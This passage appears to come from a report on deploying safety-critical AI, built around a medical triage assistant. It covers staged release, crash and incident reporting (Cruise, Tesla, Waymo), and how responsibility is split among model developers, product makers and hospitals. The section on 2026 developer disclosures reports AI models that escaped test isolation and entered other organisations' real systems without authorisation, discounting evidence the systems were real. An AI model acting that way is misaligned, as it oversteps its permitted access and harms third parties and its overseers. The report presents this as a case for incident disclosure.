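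3. **Release in stages.** The first group should include the kinds of users and times of day that the full service will meet. A release only to employees on a weekday morning would miss a lot. Each stage has to last long enough for harm to become visible.
4. **Set stopping rules in advance.** The team writes down which results will stop the release and who can stop it, including at night. Otherwise people who want to ship the update may explain away the first bad result.
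5. **Keep the means to go back.** The old version has to remain available and the team should practise returning to it. The CrowdStrike outage shows that the way back must work even when the new software has failed completely.

The last step is difficult with a model rented from a supplier. If the supplier retires the old version before its replacement has passed the tests, the team has to use an unproven model or switch the assistant off. The team should therefore negotiate a contract that keeps both versions available for a period, or use a model whose weights it can store and run itself. Staying on an old version indefinitely is also unsafe, because the team would miss corrections and improvements.

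### Choosing the first stage

The size of the first stage depends on how rare a fault the team wants to find. The team must observe 29,956 uses, by the zero-failure rule, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

Suppose the full service handles a million conversations a day and the first stage receives 1 percent of them, or 10,000 a day:

| Fault occurs once in | Uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 10,000 uses a day |
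|---|---|---|
| 100 uses | 299 | 43 minutes |
| 1,000 uses | 2,995 | 7 hours |
| 10,000 uses | 29,956 | 3 days |
| 100,000 uses | 299,572 | 30 days |

In each row, the fault will affect about three people on average during the stage. Releasing the update to everyone at once would expose about 100 people a day to the fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. The team's pilot has only 10,000 conversations a month, so finding that fault would take three months, and the supplier might have released another model by then.

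These numbers hold only if someone notices the fault every time it occurs. If users or nurses report only one occurrence in five, the team needs about 150,000 uses. The fault may also affect only emergencies. If it occurs in one emergency in 10,000, and one conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, the team would need about 30 million conversations, which is all of the service's conversations for a month. No practical first stage can find a fault that rare, so the team has to rely on written tests and on safeguards outside the model.

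Affecting three people may be acceptable if the fault is a confusing sentence, but not if the fault is advice that tells someone with a heart attack to stay at home. To check for serious faults, the team can first run the new version silently on live conversations while the old version answers users. At a million conversations a day, the new version would process 29,956 in about 43 minutes without exposing anyone to its advice. The team cannot tell from a silent run whether the new version asks good questions, so nurses should still check its advice during the first stage in which users see it.

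The team also needs to calculate how many missed emergencies should stop the release. A first stage of 30,000 conversations contains about 30 emergencies. Suppose the old version misses 1 percent of emergencies. If the team stops at the first miss, it has about a 26 percent chance of stopping a new version that is just as good, and about a 96 percent chance of stopping one that misses 10 percent. If it waits for a second miss, those chances fall to about 4 percent and 82 percent. Pausing does little harm while the old version still works, so the team should probably stop at the first miss.

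An urgent update may justify shorter stages. CrowdStrike's rule files respond to new attacks, so holding one back for three days could leave customers unprotected. Tesla also had good reason to hurry when its cars were braking unnecessarily. But even a ten-minute first stage would probably have caught the CrowdStrike fault that crashed 8.5 million computers.

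## Reporting accidents and near misses

Some faults get past every test and staged release and hurt someone or nearly do. The company then has to tell outsiders what happened, because others may face the same risk. Farag writes in *NHTSA orders crash reporting for vehicles equipped with ADAS* that when NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, in 2021, its acting head said the data would help the agency find safety problems quickly.

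Suppose 20 companies sell triage assistants built on the same model, and each learns of one case a year in which its assistant wrongly told a user to stay at home after a blow to the head. Each company could reasonably treat its case as a one-off. A regulator with all 20 reports might notice that every user was taking a blood thinner, and could warn all the companies that use the model.

A near miss is an event in which a hazard arose but luck or a quick reaction prevented harm. Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they give earlier warning. NASA has collected pilots' confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and the FAA generally does not punish pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly.

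Software companies are often good at handling incidents internally. They rate an incident by severity, alert staff at any hour, gather them in a chat channel and afterwards write a review that looks for causes rather than someone to blame. A safety-critical company needs all of these practices. But a company whose worst failure is an outage mostly decides for itself what to tell outsiders, and treats the announcement as public relations. A safety regulator also needs the embarrassing facts, often before the company fully understands them.

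### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw the pedestrian in front of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit the pedestrian at about 19 miles per hour and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

In January 2024 Cruise (2024) published a report on its dealings with regulators by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the first impact, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it either. The second movement was the taxi's own fault, and had several causes:

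1. Just before the impact, the taxi's lidar could see only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed the pedestrian beside the car and recorded a side impact.
2. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after this kind of side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so it went looking for another place.
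4. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.
5. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped when the rotation of one wheel no longer matched the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Pulling over is a sensible safety response to many collisions, but not when someone may be under the car. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the taxi stationary, and recalled 950 vehicles in November.

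### What Cruise told regulators

The first news reports blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise paged up to 200 more employees into an online "war room", where the discussion soon centred on correcting the story. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Staff knew nothing conclusive about the dragging that night, according to Quinn Emanuel, but they learned of it before they briefed any regulator:

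| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45 am | A director tells the war room that the taxi moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:00 and 6:45 am | Two meetings, attended by more than 100 people in all, discuss the dragging |
| 6:28 am | The full 45-second video reaches the war room |
| 10:30 am | Cruise briefs NHTSA, but the video cuts out before the dragging and nobody mentions it |
| 11:30 am | Cruise briefs California's DMV, again with connection problems and without mentioning the dragging |
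| About 12:30 pm | Cruise calls the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates robotaxis, and leaves out the dragging |
| 1:40 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 pm | Cruise files its first written report with NHTSA, which omits the dragging |
| 3:30 pm | City officials see the full video without interruption, and ask about the dragging |

Cruise planned to play the video and answer any questions. This would have been a poor approach even with a good connection, because officials who have just watched a person being hit may not notice what the car does next. The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended at the first stop. It learned of the second movement from another agency.

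On its form, NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had a paralegal draft the report, who did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The draft went to two lawyers and a communications director. Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Before the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news of the incident or the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, meaning only the pedestrian's medical condition, and the paralegal filed the same account again. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in its crash reports to NHTSA on 3 November, a day after describing it in its recall report. By then its owner, General Motors (GM), had pressed Cruise to add it.

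The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which supports that conclusion. But one interviewee recalled hearing that an employee had said something like "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it did not interview the regulators.

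In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, so no court tested the evidence of intent.

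### What the silence cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused driverless service everywhere within days. Until then, its other taxis had the same fault and kept carrying passengers for three weeks. A regulator that knew on the first day that a Cruise taxi had dragged a pedestrian could have asked for a pause or a correction at once.

The penalties followed over the next year:

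- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise said it had offered to play the video for the commission. One CPUC employee swore to having received no such offer, as did the analyst who had taken Cruise's call.
- NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also had to submit a plan for better crash reporting and regular reports on its software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. The company went back over its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.
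- The agreement with prosecutors added a $500,000 fine and three years of obligations, including a safety compliance programme.

These fines total about $2.1 million, much less than the settlement with the pedestrian, which SFist (2024) reported as $8 million. Losing permission to operate did Cruise far more damage. It cut 24 percent of its workforce in December 2023, and 11 people involved in the briefings left. A year later, GM (2024) stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and resources it would need. Full disclosure might not have saved Cruise, since the engineering fault alone could have justified a suspension. But a company can show a regulator test results after fixing a software fault, and it has no comparable way to prove that its next report will be complete.

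### The rules now in force

Cruise had one day to file its first report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, allows five days. More time can improve a first report, but Cruise's staff knew the most important fact about six hours after the crash.

Device makers and the developers of the most capable AI models have duties of their own. The main rules are:

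| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order: serious crashes | A crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag opens; for self-driving vehicles, also a crash after which a vehicle needs towing | 5 days |
| NHTSA's order: other crashes of self-driving vehicles | Mainly crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage, or in which the vehicle struck something | The 15th of the next month |
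| FDA rules for device makers | A death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| California's law on frontier AI | A "critical safety incident", such as a catastrophe, or a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
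| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident, including a death, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |

NHTSA's order applies if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The deadline runs from the moment a company hears of the crash, even from a news story or a lawsuit. The company cannot wait to verify the facts. If information is missing, it must send what it has and update the report later. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report filed 90 days late could cost about $2.5 million.

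Under the 2025 order, companies also no longer have to update a report when nothing has changed, or file monthly reports when they have had no crashes, according to a 2026 NHTSA notice. Mondaq reports that the agency plans to make the order a permanent rule. The data still need careful reading because companies sometimes reported driver assistance as self-driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the records. Companies may also ask the agency to keep the written account of a crash confidential, which makes it harder for competitors to learn from the crash.

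### Would anyone hear about a harmful answer?

Suppose a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to rest at home. Whether the company has to report this depends on what kind of product the chatbot is, where the person lives and what happens next:

| Event | FDA device rules | California's law | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user of a chatbot regulated as a device dies | Report | No report | Report if the user was in the EU, within 10 days under the code |
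| The same user ignores the advice, calls an ambulance and recovers | Probably report, as a malfunction | No report | Probably no report |
| The user of a consumer chatbot that is not regulated as a device dies | No report | No report | Report if the user was in the EU, within 10 days under the code |

The EU answers are for a chatbot that runs on one of the models the rule covers. The model's developer must report, and that may not be the company that sells the chatbot. California's law is aimed at much larger disasters. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

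An American company whose health chatbot is not a device may therefore have no duty under these rules to tell any regulator about a death. The family might sue, but a lawsuit is a slow way to warn other users. Only the FDA's rules are likely to cover the near miss, and they apply only if the company has accepted that its product is a device. This is a drawback of the disclaimers that keep health assistants outside device regulation.

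A company with a duty to report harm must first find out about it. A car crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, but when someone closes a chat window and later dies at home, there is neither. The company therefore needs a way for relatives and doctors to report problems, and someone to search for cases. By searching death records as well as the insurer's claims, the triage team can also find people who died without treatment.

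### Tesla's late reports and Waymo's school buses

In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The rules at the time required most of these reports within one or five days. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA wanted to know what caused the delays and whether Tesla's fix would prevent more. It followed up with a formal request, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (NHTSA, 2025). The audit was still open a year later.

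An unintentional data fault is a plausible explanation for Tesla's late crash reports, since the company collects crash data automatically from millions of cars. But until late reports arrive, a fleet looks safer than it is, and a regulator may miss a pattern. NHTSA could spot these delays because Tesla eventually filed the reports. It would have had much more trouble finding crashes that the company never reported.

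In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. The company had already sent the cars an update in November, and said that nobody had been injured. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year, and said that several happened after Waymo had updated its software.

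NHTSA's order requires reports only of physical impacts, so Waymo had no duty under it to report a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone. The agency can still investigate other incidents when it learns of them, as it did here. In a city where the school district wasn't watching for violations, the same problem might have gone uncounted. A company can fill this gap by treating certain violations as reportable even when there is no collision, and passing a school bus should be among the highest priorities.

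### Disclosures by AI developers in 2026

General AI developers faced a similar choice in the summer of 2026, when models under test reached other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had found the cases by reviewing its own test records, and encouraged other developers to do the same.

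The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that this contradicts Anthropic's July explanation. Anthropic had said in July that it would update its account if details changed, and a company that never revised its first explanation would be more worrying.

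Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more cases. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR can see further transcripts and receive confidential information from employees.

Outsiders made some events public. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Meta and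 Google confirmed the events.

### Is voluntary disclosure enough?

These disclosures are good evidence that companies will sometimes publish damaging facts when no rule clearly requires it. California's law, for example, covers a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone. Anthropic looked for incidents, published the results and invited outside investigators, and a narrow rule might never have required this. Strict rules can also lead people to report too narrowly. Some Cruise employees thought NHTSA's form covered only the collision itself, and they left out what followed. People may speak more freely when they do not expect a fine, which is why aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes.

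Under voluntary reporting, outsiders cannot tell a company that had no incidents from one that did not look for them. The company that searches hardest may also look the most dangerous. Even a willing company chooses when to announce an incident, which records to search and how to describe what happened. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work. The Cruise case supports that view, although the company broke the rule. Because Cruise had to file a written account, regulators and prosecutors had a document to compare with the video. A company that had merely kept quiet would have been harder to hold to account.

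Combining mandatory and voluntary reporting would be better than using either alone. Developers should have to report deaths, serious injuries and unauthorised access to other people's systems, because these events are serious and fairly easy to define. Near misses are harder to define and much more numerous, so a confidential, voluntary channel that protects people who report promptly and honestly would probably collect more of them than a mandate would. Developers could set up such a channel together before any law requires it.

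### What a usable report contains

Someone who was not there should be able to understand the event from the report and check whether their own product has the same fault. The report needs:

1. **The whole sequence.** It should cover what happened before, during and after the harm, in plain words and with times. A video or log can support this account but cannot replace it.
2. **The exact version** of the model and of everything around it that affects the output.
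3. **The system's inputs and decisions.** Cruise's report would have needed to explain that the software recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.
4. **The actions of the people involved**, including anyone who was supposed to catch the error.
5. **The harm**, and how much worse it could have been.
6. **The number of other users or machines exposed**, and what the company has done to protect them.
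7. **The facts still missing**, and when the company expects to have them.

Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior safety officer or engineer approve every crash report. Either might have caught Cruise's omission by comparing the draft with the full video. The company should also put one named person in charge of the response, who should give the same facts to everyone who briefs a regulator.

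A first report from the triage team might read:

> At 10:14 pm on 3 March, a user aged 58 reported nausea and jaw pain. The assistant (release 4.2) asked two of its five questions about warning signs and advised rest at home. The user called an ambulance two hours later and is in hospital after a heart attack. The software had skipped the other three questions because the user changed the subject. No nurse had reviewed the conversation. We have found 31 other conversations with skipped questions, and nurses have reached 29 of those users. We returned to release 4.1 at 9:00 am on 4 March. We do not yet know whether the delay worsened the injury, or whether release 4.1 can skip questions too.

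The last sentence is uncomfortable to send, and a lawyer might want to remove it, but the regulator needs it to know that users may still be in danger. The team should therefore test release 4.1 that day and send the result as soon as it has one.

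## Dividing responsibility between model developers, product makers and users

The triage team may be unable to complete such a report alone. If the assistant runs on another company's model, only that company knows how it trained the model and what it changed in the latest version. If a hospital offers the assistant to its patients, only the hospital may know what happened to them afterwards. Each organisation can do its own work properly and still skip a check because it assumed another had done it.

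### Who can know, test and change what

Suppose the insurer licenses its triage assistant to a hospital, whose patients use it at home. Four parties now affect whether someone having a stroke gets help in time:

| Party | Can know | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, known weaknesses, planned updates | The model's general medical knowledge, and whether it gives in to a user's objections | The model, its built-in filters and the date it retires old versions |
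| Product maker (the insurer) | The hazard list, the instructions and the conversations | The finished assistant, with written emergencies and volunteers | The fixed questions, the rules outside the model and the choice of model |
| Hospital | Its patients, its staffing and what happened to people who came in | The assistant on its own past cases | Nurse cover, callback times and whether to offer the assistant at all |
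| Patient | Their symptoms, and whether they followed the advice | Almost nothing | What they tell the assistant and what they do next |

Now suppose the model developer trains a new version to give shorter answers because most of its customers like them. In the triage assistant, this version asks fewer follow-up questions. The insurer's team notices that conversations are shorter and assumes this is an improvement. The hospital treats three stroke patients who arrived late, but its doctors don't know that all three had used the assistant. Anyone who knew all of these facts would investigate at once.

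Privacy makes it harder to combine the facts about a failure. The hospital cannot freely hand over medical records, and the model developer may have promised its business customers not to keep their conversations. That promise protects patients, but the developer then depends on the product maker to report failures.

OpenAI makes both the model and the product in ChatGPT Health, so responsibility is not split between a model developer and a separate product maker. A water utility may have an equipment supplier and an engineering contractor between it and the model's developer.

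### What developers' terms require

Model developers assign some of the responsibility through their usage policies. The 2025 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI both required a professional's involvement in some high-risk uses, but their scope differed. Anthropic's requirement covered fields such as healthcare, law and insurance, and applied only when the model's output went to consumers, so it did not cover a tool for a hospital's own doctors. OpenAI also prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including medicine, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

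Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API were stricter. They barred developers from using the service in clinical practice, to give medical advice, or in any way that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. The triage team could not have used Gemini under those terms, however well it tested its assistant. Model developers revise such terms often, so a product maker should check them before choosing a model and again at each renewal.

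Consumer terms mostly limit what the developer owes users. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers, which leaves users to judge the answers themselves. A doctor, by contrast, has professional duties and can be sued for malpractice. The firm adds that consumer protection law may still apply to the companies' claims about their products.

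A developer with thousands of business customers has good reasons for such terms, since it cannot inspect every product and a written rule lets it cut off customers who break the rule. But if the developer never checks whether a nurse oversees a triage product, the rule protects it legally and does very little to protect patients.

### The older licence exclusions

Software companies have excluded dangerous uses in their licences for decades. Sun Microsystems' licence for the Java programming language stated that the software was not designed for nuclear facilities. Apple's licence for its iTunes music player ruled out use in nuclear plants, air traffic control and life support. These exclusions did little harm, because nuclear operators have engineers who choose suitable software.

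At the time of the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's terms ruled out using its software for life support, aircraft navigation or anything else where a failure could cause death or severe injury. Hospitals and emergency call centres ran it anyway, on ordinary office computers that had become essential to their work. CrowdStrike sold to these organisations, so the exclusion shifted the risk onto them without reducing it.

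The chip maker Texas Instruments has used a better form of exclusion. Its standard notice ruled out life support and similar uses unless the company and its customer signed an agreement specifically about that use. A model developer could likewise prohibit such uses by default and allow them once it has agreed with the product maker on testing, updates and liability.

An exclusion also binds only the people who accepted it. Naibel Benavides Leon had no contract with Tesla, but a jury still assigned the company a third of the responsibility for her death.

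### What frontier safety frameworks leave out

Model developers' safety frameworks are meant to address large-scale dangers, not medical errors in products built on their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have a similar focus.

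At full scale, the triage assistant could miss 3,650 emergencies a year, a large number even by OpenAI's definition. The framework would still not detect the problem, because it tests for dangerous abilities and a missed heart attack comes from the lack of an ability.

Developers can reasonably focus these documents on catastrophic risks, because few outsiders can test for them and medicine already has regulators. OpenAI also works on health separately, and Epstein Becker Green reports that physicians reviewed more than 600,000 model outputs during development. The triage team could treat that review as a reason to choose the model, but not as evidence about its own assistant.

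### The FDA's answer

According to Covington, the FDA's discussion paper makes the manufacturer of the finished device responsible for evaluating it. This means one company cannot blame another for a missing test, but the manufacturer has to answer for a component whose workings it cannot examine.

The FDA has asked for comments on a partial remedy, the "Foundation Model Device Master File". "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model. The process would have three steps:

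1. The model's developer voluntarily sends the FDA confidential information about the model.
2. The developer allows a particular device maker to refer to the file in its application.
3. FDA reviewers read the file together with the application, without showing it to the device maker or the public.

The FDA already does something similar with drugs, as the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc explains in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026). A company that makes gel capsules may want to keep its ingredients secret, but the agency has to know them to assess a drug sold in those capsules.

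According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health tests and for different patient groups, and the developer's commitments about updates. One file could serve every device maker that uses the model, but it would not clear the model for any medical use. Device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

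Developers may not bother to file. Innolitics, a consultancy, quotes the FDA's question about how to make the files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". It answers that sharing this information makes customers' products easier to authorise, which could win the developer business.

Secrecy also makes a file less useful to the device maker. If the file records that the model tends to lose track of medicines mentioned early in a long conversation, an FDA reviewer could ask the triage team about this, but the team needed to know it months earlier, when it was listing hazards. The device maker also needs information from the developer after release. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* observes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the product, and a device maker can do that much better if the developer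 tells it what has changed.

### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The "provider" of a high-risk AI system has to manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name is the provider. Under Article 25, another organisation becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
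- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. A European hospital that writes instructions for an office chatbot to sort patients arriving in its emergency department could therefore become a provider under the Act, even if it hasn't written any software.

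The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If its terms of service include such a statement, the hospital can have all of a provider's duties but no right to that help.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or other component inside it to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give the provider. Separately, since August 2025 the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the models' abilities and limits for companies that build on them.

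In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to begin that August. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 25 follows the same timetable. OpenAI avoided the question at first by launching ChatGPT Health outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as Epstein Becker Green notes.

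### What hospitals and companies told the FDA

The comment period on the FDA's discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. Vaidya reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be accountable for these devices because they think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

Hospitals also worry about whether they have the staff and resources to monitor AI devices. A hospital with one information technology manager cannot investigate why a language model changed its advice. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA recommendations on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, it had asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the lack of resources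 for oversight. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports its concern that small and rural hospitals may not have the staff for this work.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, is more worried about rules that are badly matched to risk. It warned that these could delay useful products, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. Its comments include several specific requests:

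- **Gradual requirements.** If a small difference in how the FDA describes a product leads to much heavier duties, companies will design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.
- **No automatic penalty for patient-facing products.** The Chamber considers a tool that gathers information for a later appointment much less risky than one that tells a patient to change a dose now.
- **Tests of specific tasks.** A general finding of "competency" could suggest that a system has human-like abilities, so the Chamber prefers tests of defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care.
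- **Shared standards.** It wants the FDA to develop evaluation methods with industry and standards bodies.

The requested task-specific tests would suit the triage team well because its assistant performs only one task. The Chamber's point about patients is sound for the tool that prepares an appointment, since a clinician will see the result, but not for an assistant that advises someone alone at home at night.

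The same disagreement appeared in the earlier consultation, which drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, was among the groups that considered those rules sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The Consumer Technology Association took a middle position in a letter that predates the discussion paper. It asked the FDA to check first whether existing oversight covers generative AI, but accepted that rules written for physical devices would need meaningful adaptation.

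Healthcare providers have the better argument about responsibility for the product itself, because a hospital cannot retrain a model or see how it fails elsewhere. But a product such as Epic's sepsis model also needs testing on each hospital's own patients, so the maker cannot do everything. A sensible division would be for the maker to supply a ready-made local test, with cases, instructions and a pass mark, and for the hospital to run it and report the result. A small hospital could do this in a few days.

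### State lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 without waiting for the FDA, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

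OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It can fairly argue that one set of national rules would be easier to follow than nine court judgments. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide may also be hard, because people in a crisis usually have several serious problems at once.

In cases like these, a claim that a company misled the public does not depend on whether its chatbot is a medical device, so a company can stay outside the FDA's rules and still have to defend its safety claims in court. OpenAI built both the model and the chatbot, so it has no separate product maker to blame. A start-up that sells a health chatbot built on another company's model would probably be sued first, and would then need records from the model's developer to defend itself.

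### When the customer wants less supplier control

Hospitals want model suppliers to take more responsibility for how their models behave. In 2026 the US Department of Defense objected when a supplier wanted a say in how the military used its model.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that such surveillance would violate basic rights. The first argument resembles a carmaker's warning not to use driver assistance in fog, in that the maker limits the conditions in which its product should be used.

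The government refused any restrictions. It argued that the military already has to obey the law, and that a private company should not be able to veto lawful operations. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of the company's products in defence work. Officials feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation it disapproved of. Anthropic said in a court filing that it did not have the access to do this once the military was running the model.

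Courts have reached different conclusions about two parallel designations, which rest on different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | A federal court in California finds one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk |
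| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

Every safety-critical customer should share the government's worry about unexpected changes. The usual remedy is a fixed version that the customer has tested and controls, and it could work for the military too. It would not settle the rest of the dispute, because a fixed model can still refuse requests it was trained to refuse, and the two sides disagree about who should decide which uses are acceptable. Elected governments have a much stronger claim to make that decision than a company. But a supplier may know better than its customer where the model fails, and a customer that treats every warning about those failures as interference will receive fewer warnings.

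The war in Iran showed how little a supplier may know about the use of its model. One US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* describes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The military's targeting system, made by Palantir, reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that he said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Until it does, Anthropic cannot learn whether its model contributed to the deaths or how to prevent a repeat.

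### What the contract should settle

A contract can fill many of these gaps before anyone is hurt. Hall Render advises companies that depend on another firm's model to review their arrangements for transparency, versions, audits, update notices, incidents and contingency plans. The triage team could ask its model developer for these terms:

| Issue | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | The contract names emergency triage for adults as an allowed use, and overrides any general exclusion of medical advice |
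| Known weaknesses | The developer discloses test results and failures that bear on medical conversations, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary |
| Changes | The developer gives 90 days' notice of changes to the model, its filters or its hidden instructions, and keeps the old version running until the new one has passed the team's tests |
| Urgent fixes | The developer may shorten the notice for a serious security flaw, but must tell the team at once what it changed |
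| Incidents | Each side tells the other within 24 hours about a failure that could hurt someone, including failures in other customers' products with the names removed |
| Records | Both sides keep the records needed to reconstruct a conversation, and agree who may read them and for how long |
| Regulators | The developer answers the FDA's questions directly, or lets the team refer to a master file |
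| Suspension | The developer may not cut off the service without warning except in defined emergencies, and the team maintains a fallback that works without the model |
| Liability | Each side pays for harm caused by what it controls, and carries enough insurance to do so |

The incident term also helps the team meet its own reporting deadlines. If the FDA requires a report within five working days and the developer takes two weeks to explain a fault, the team will have little to report.

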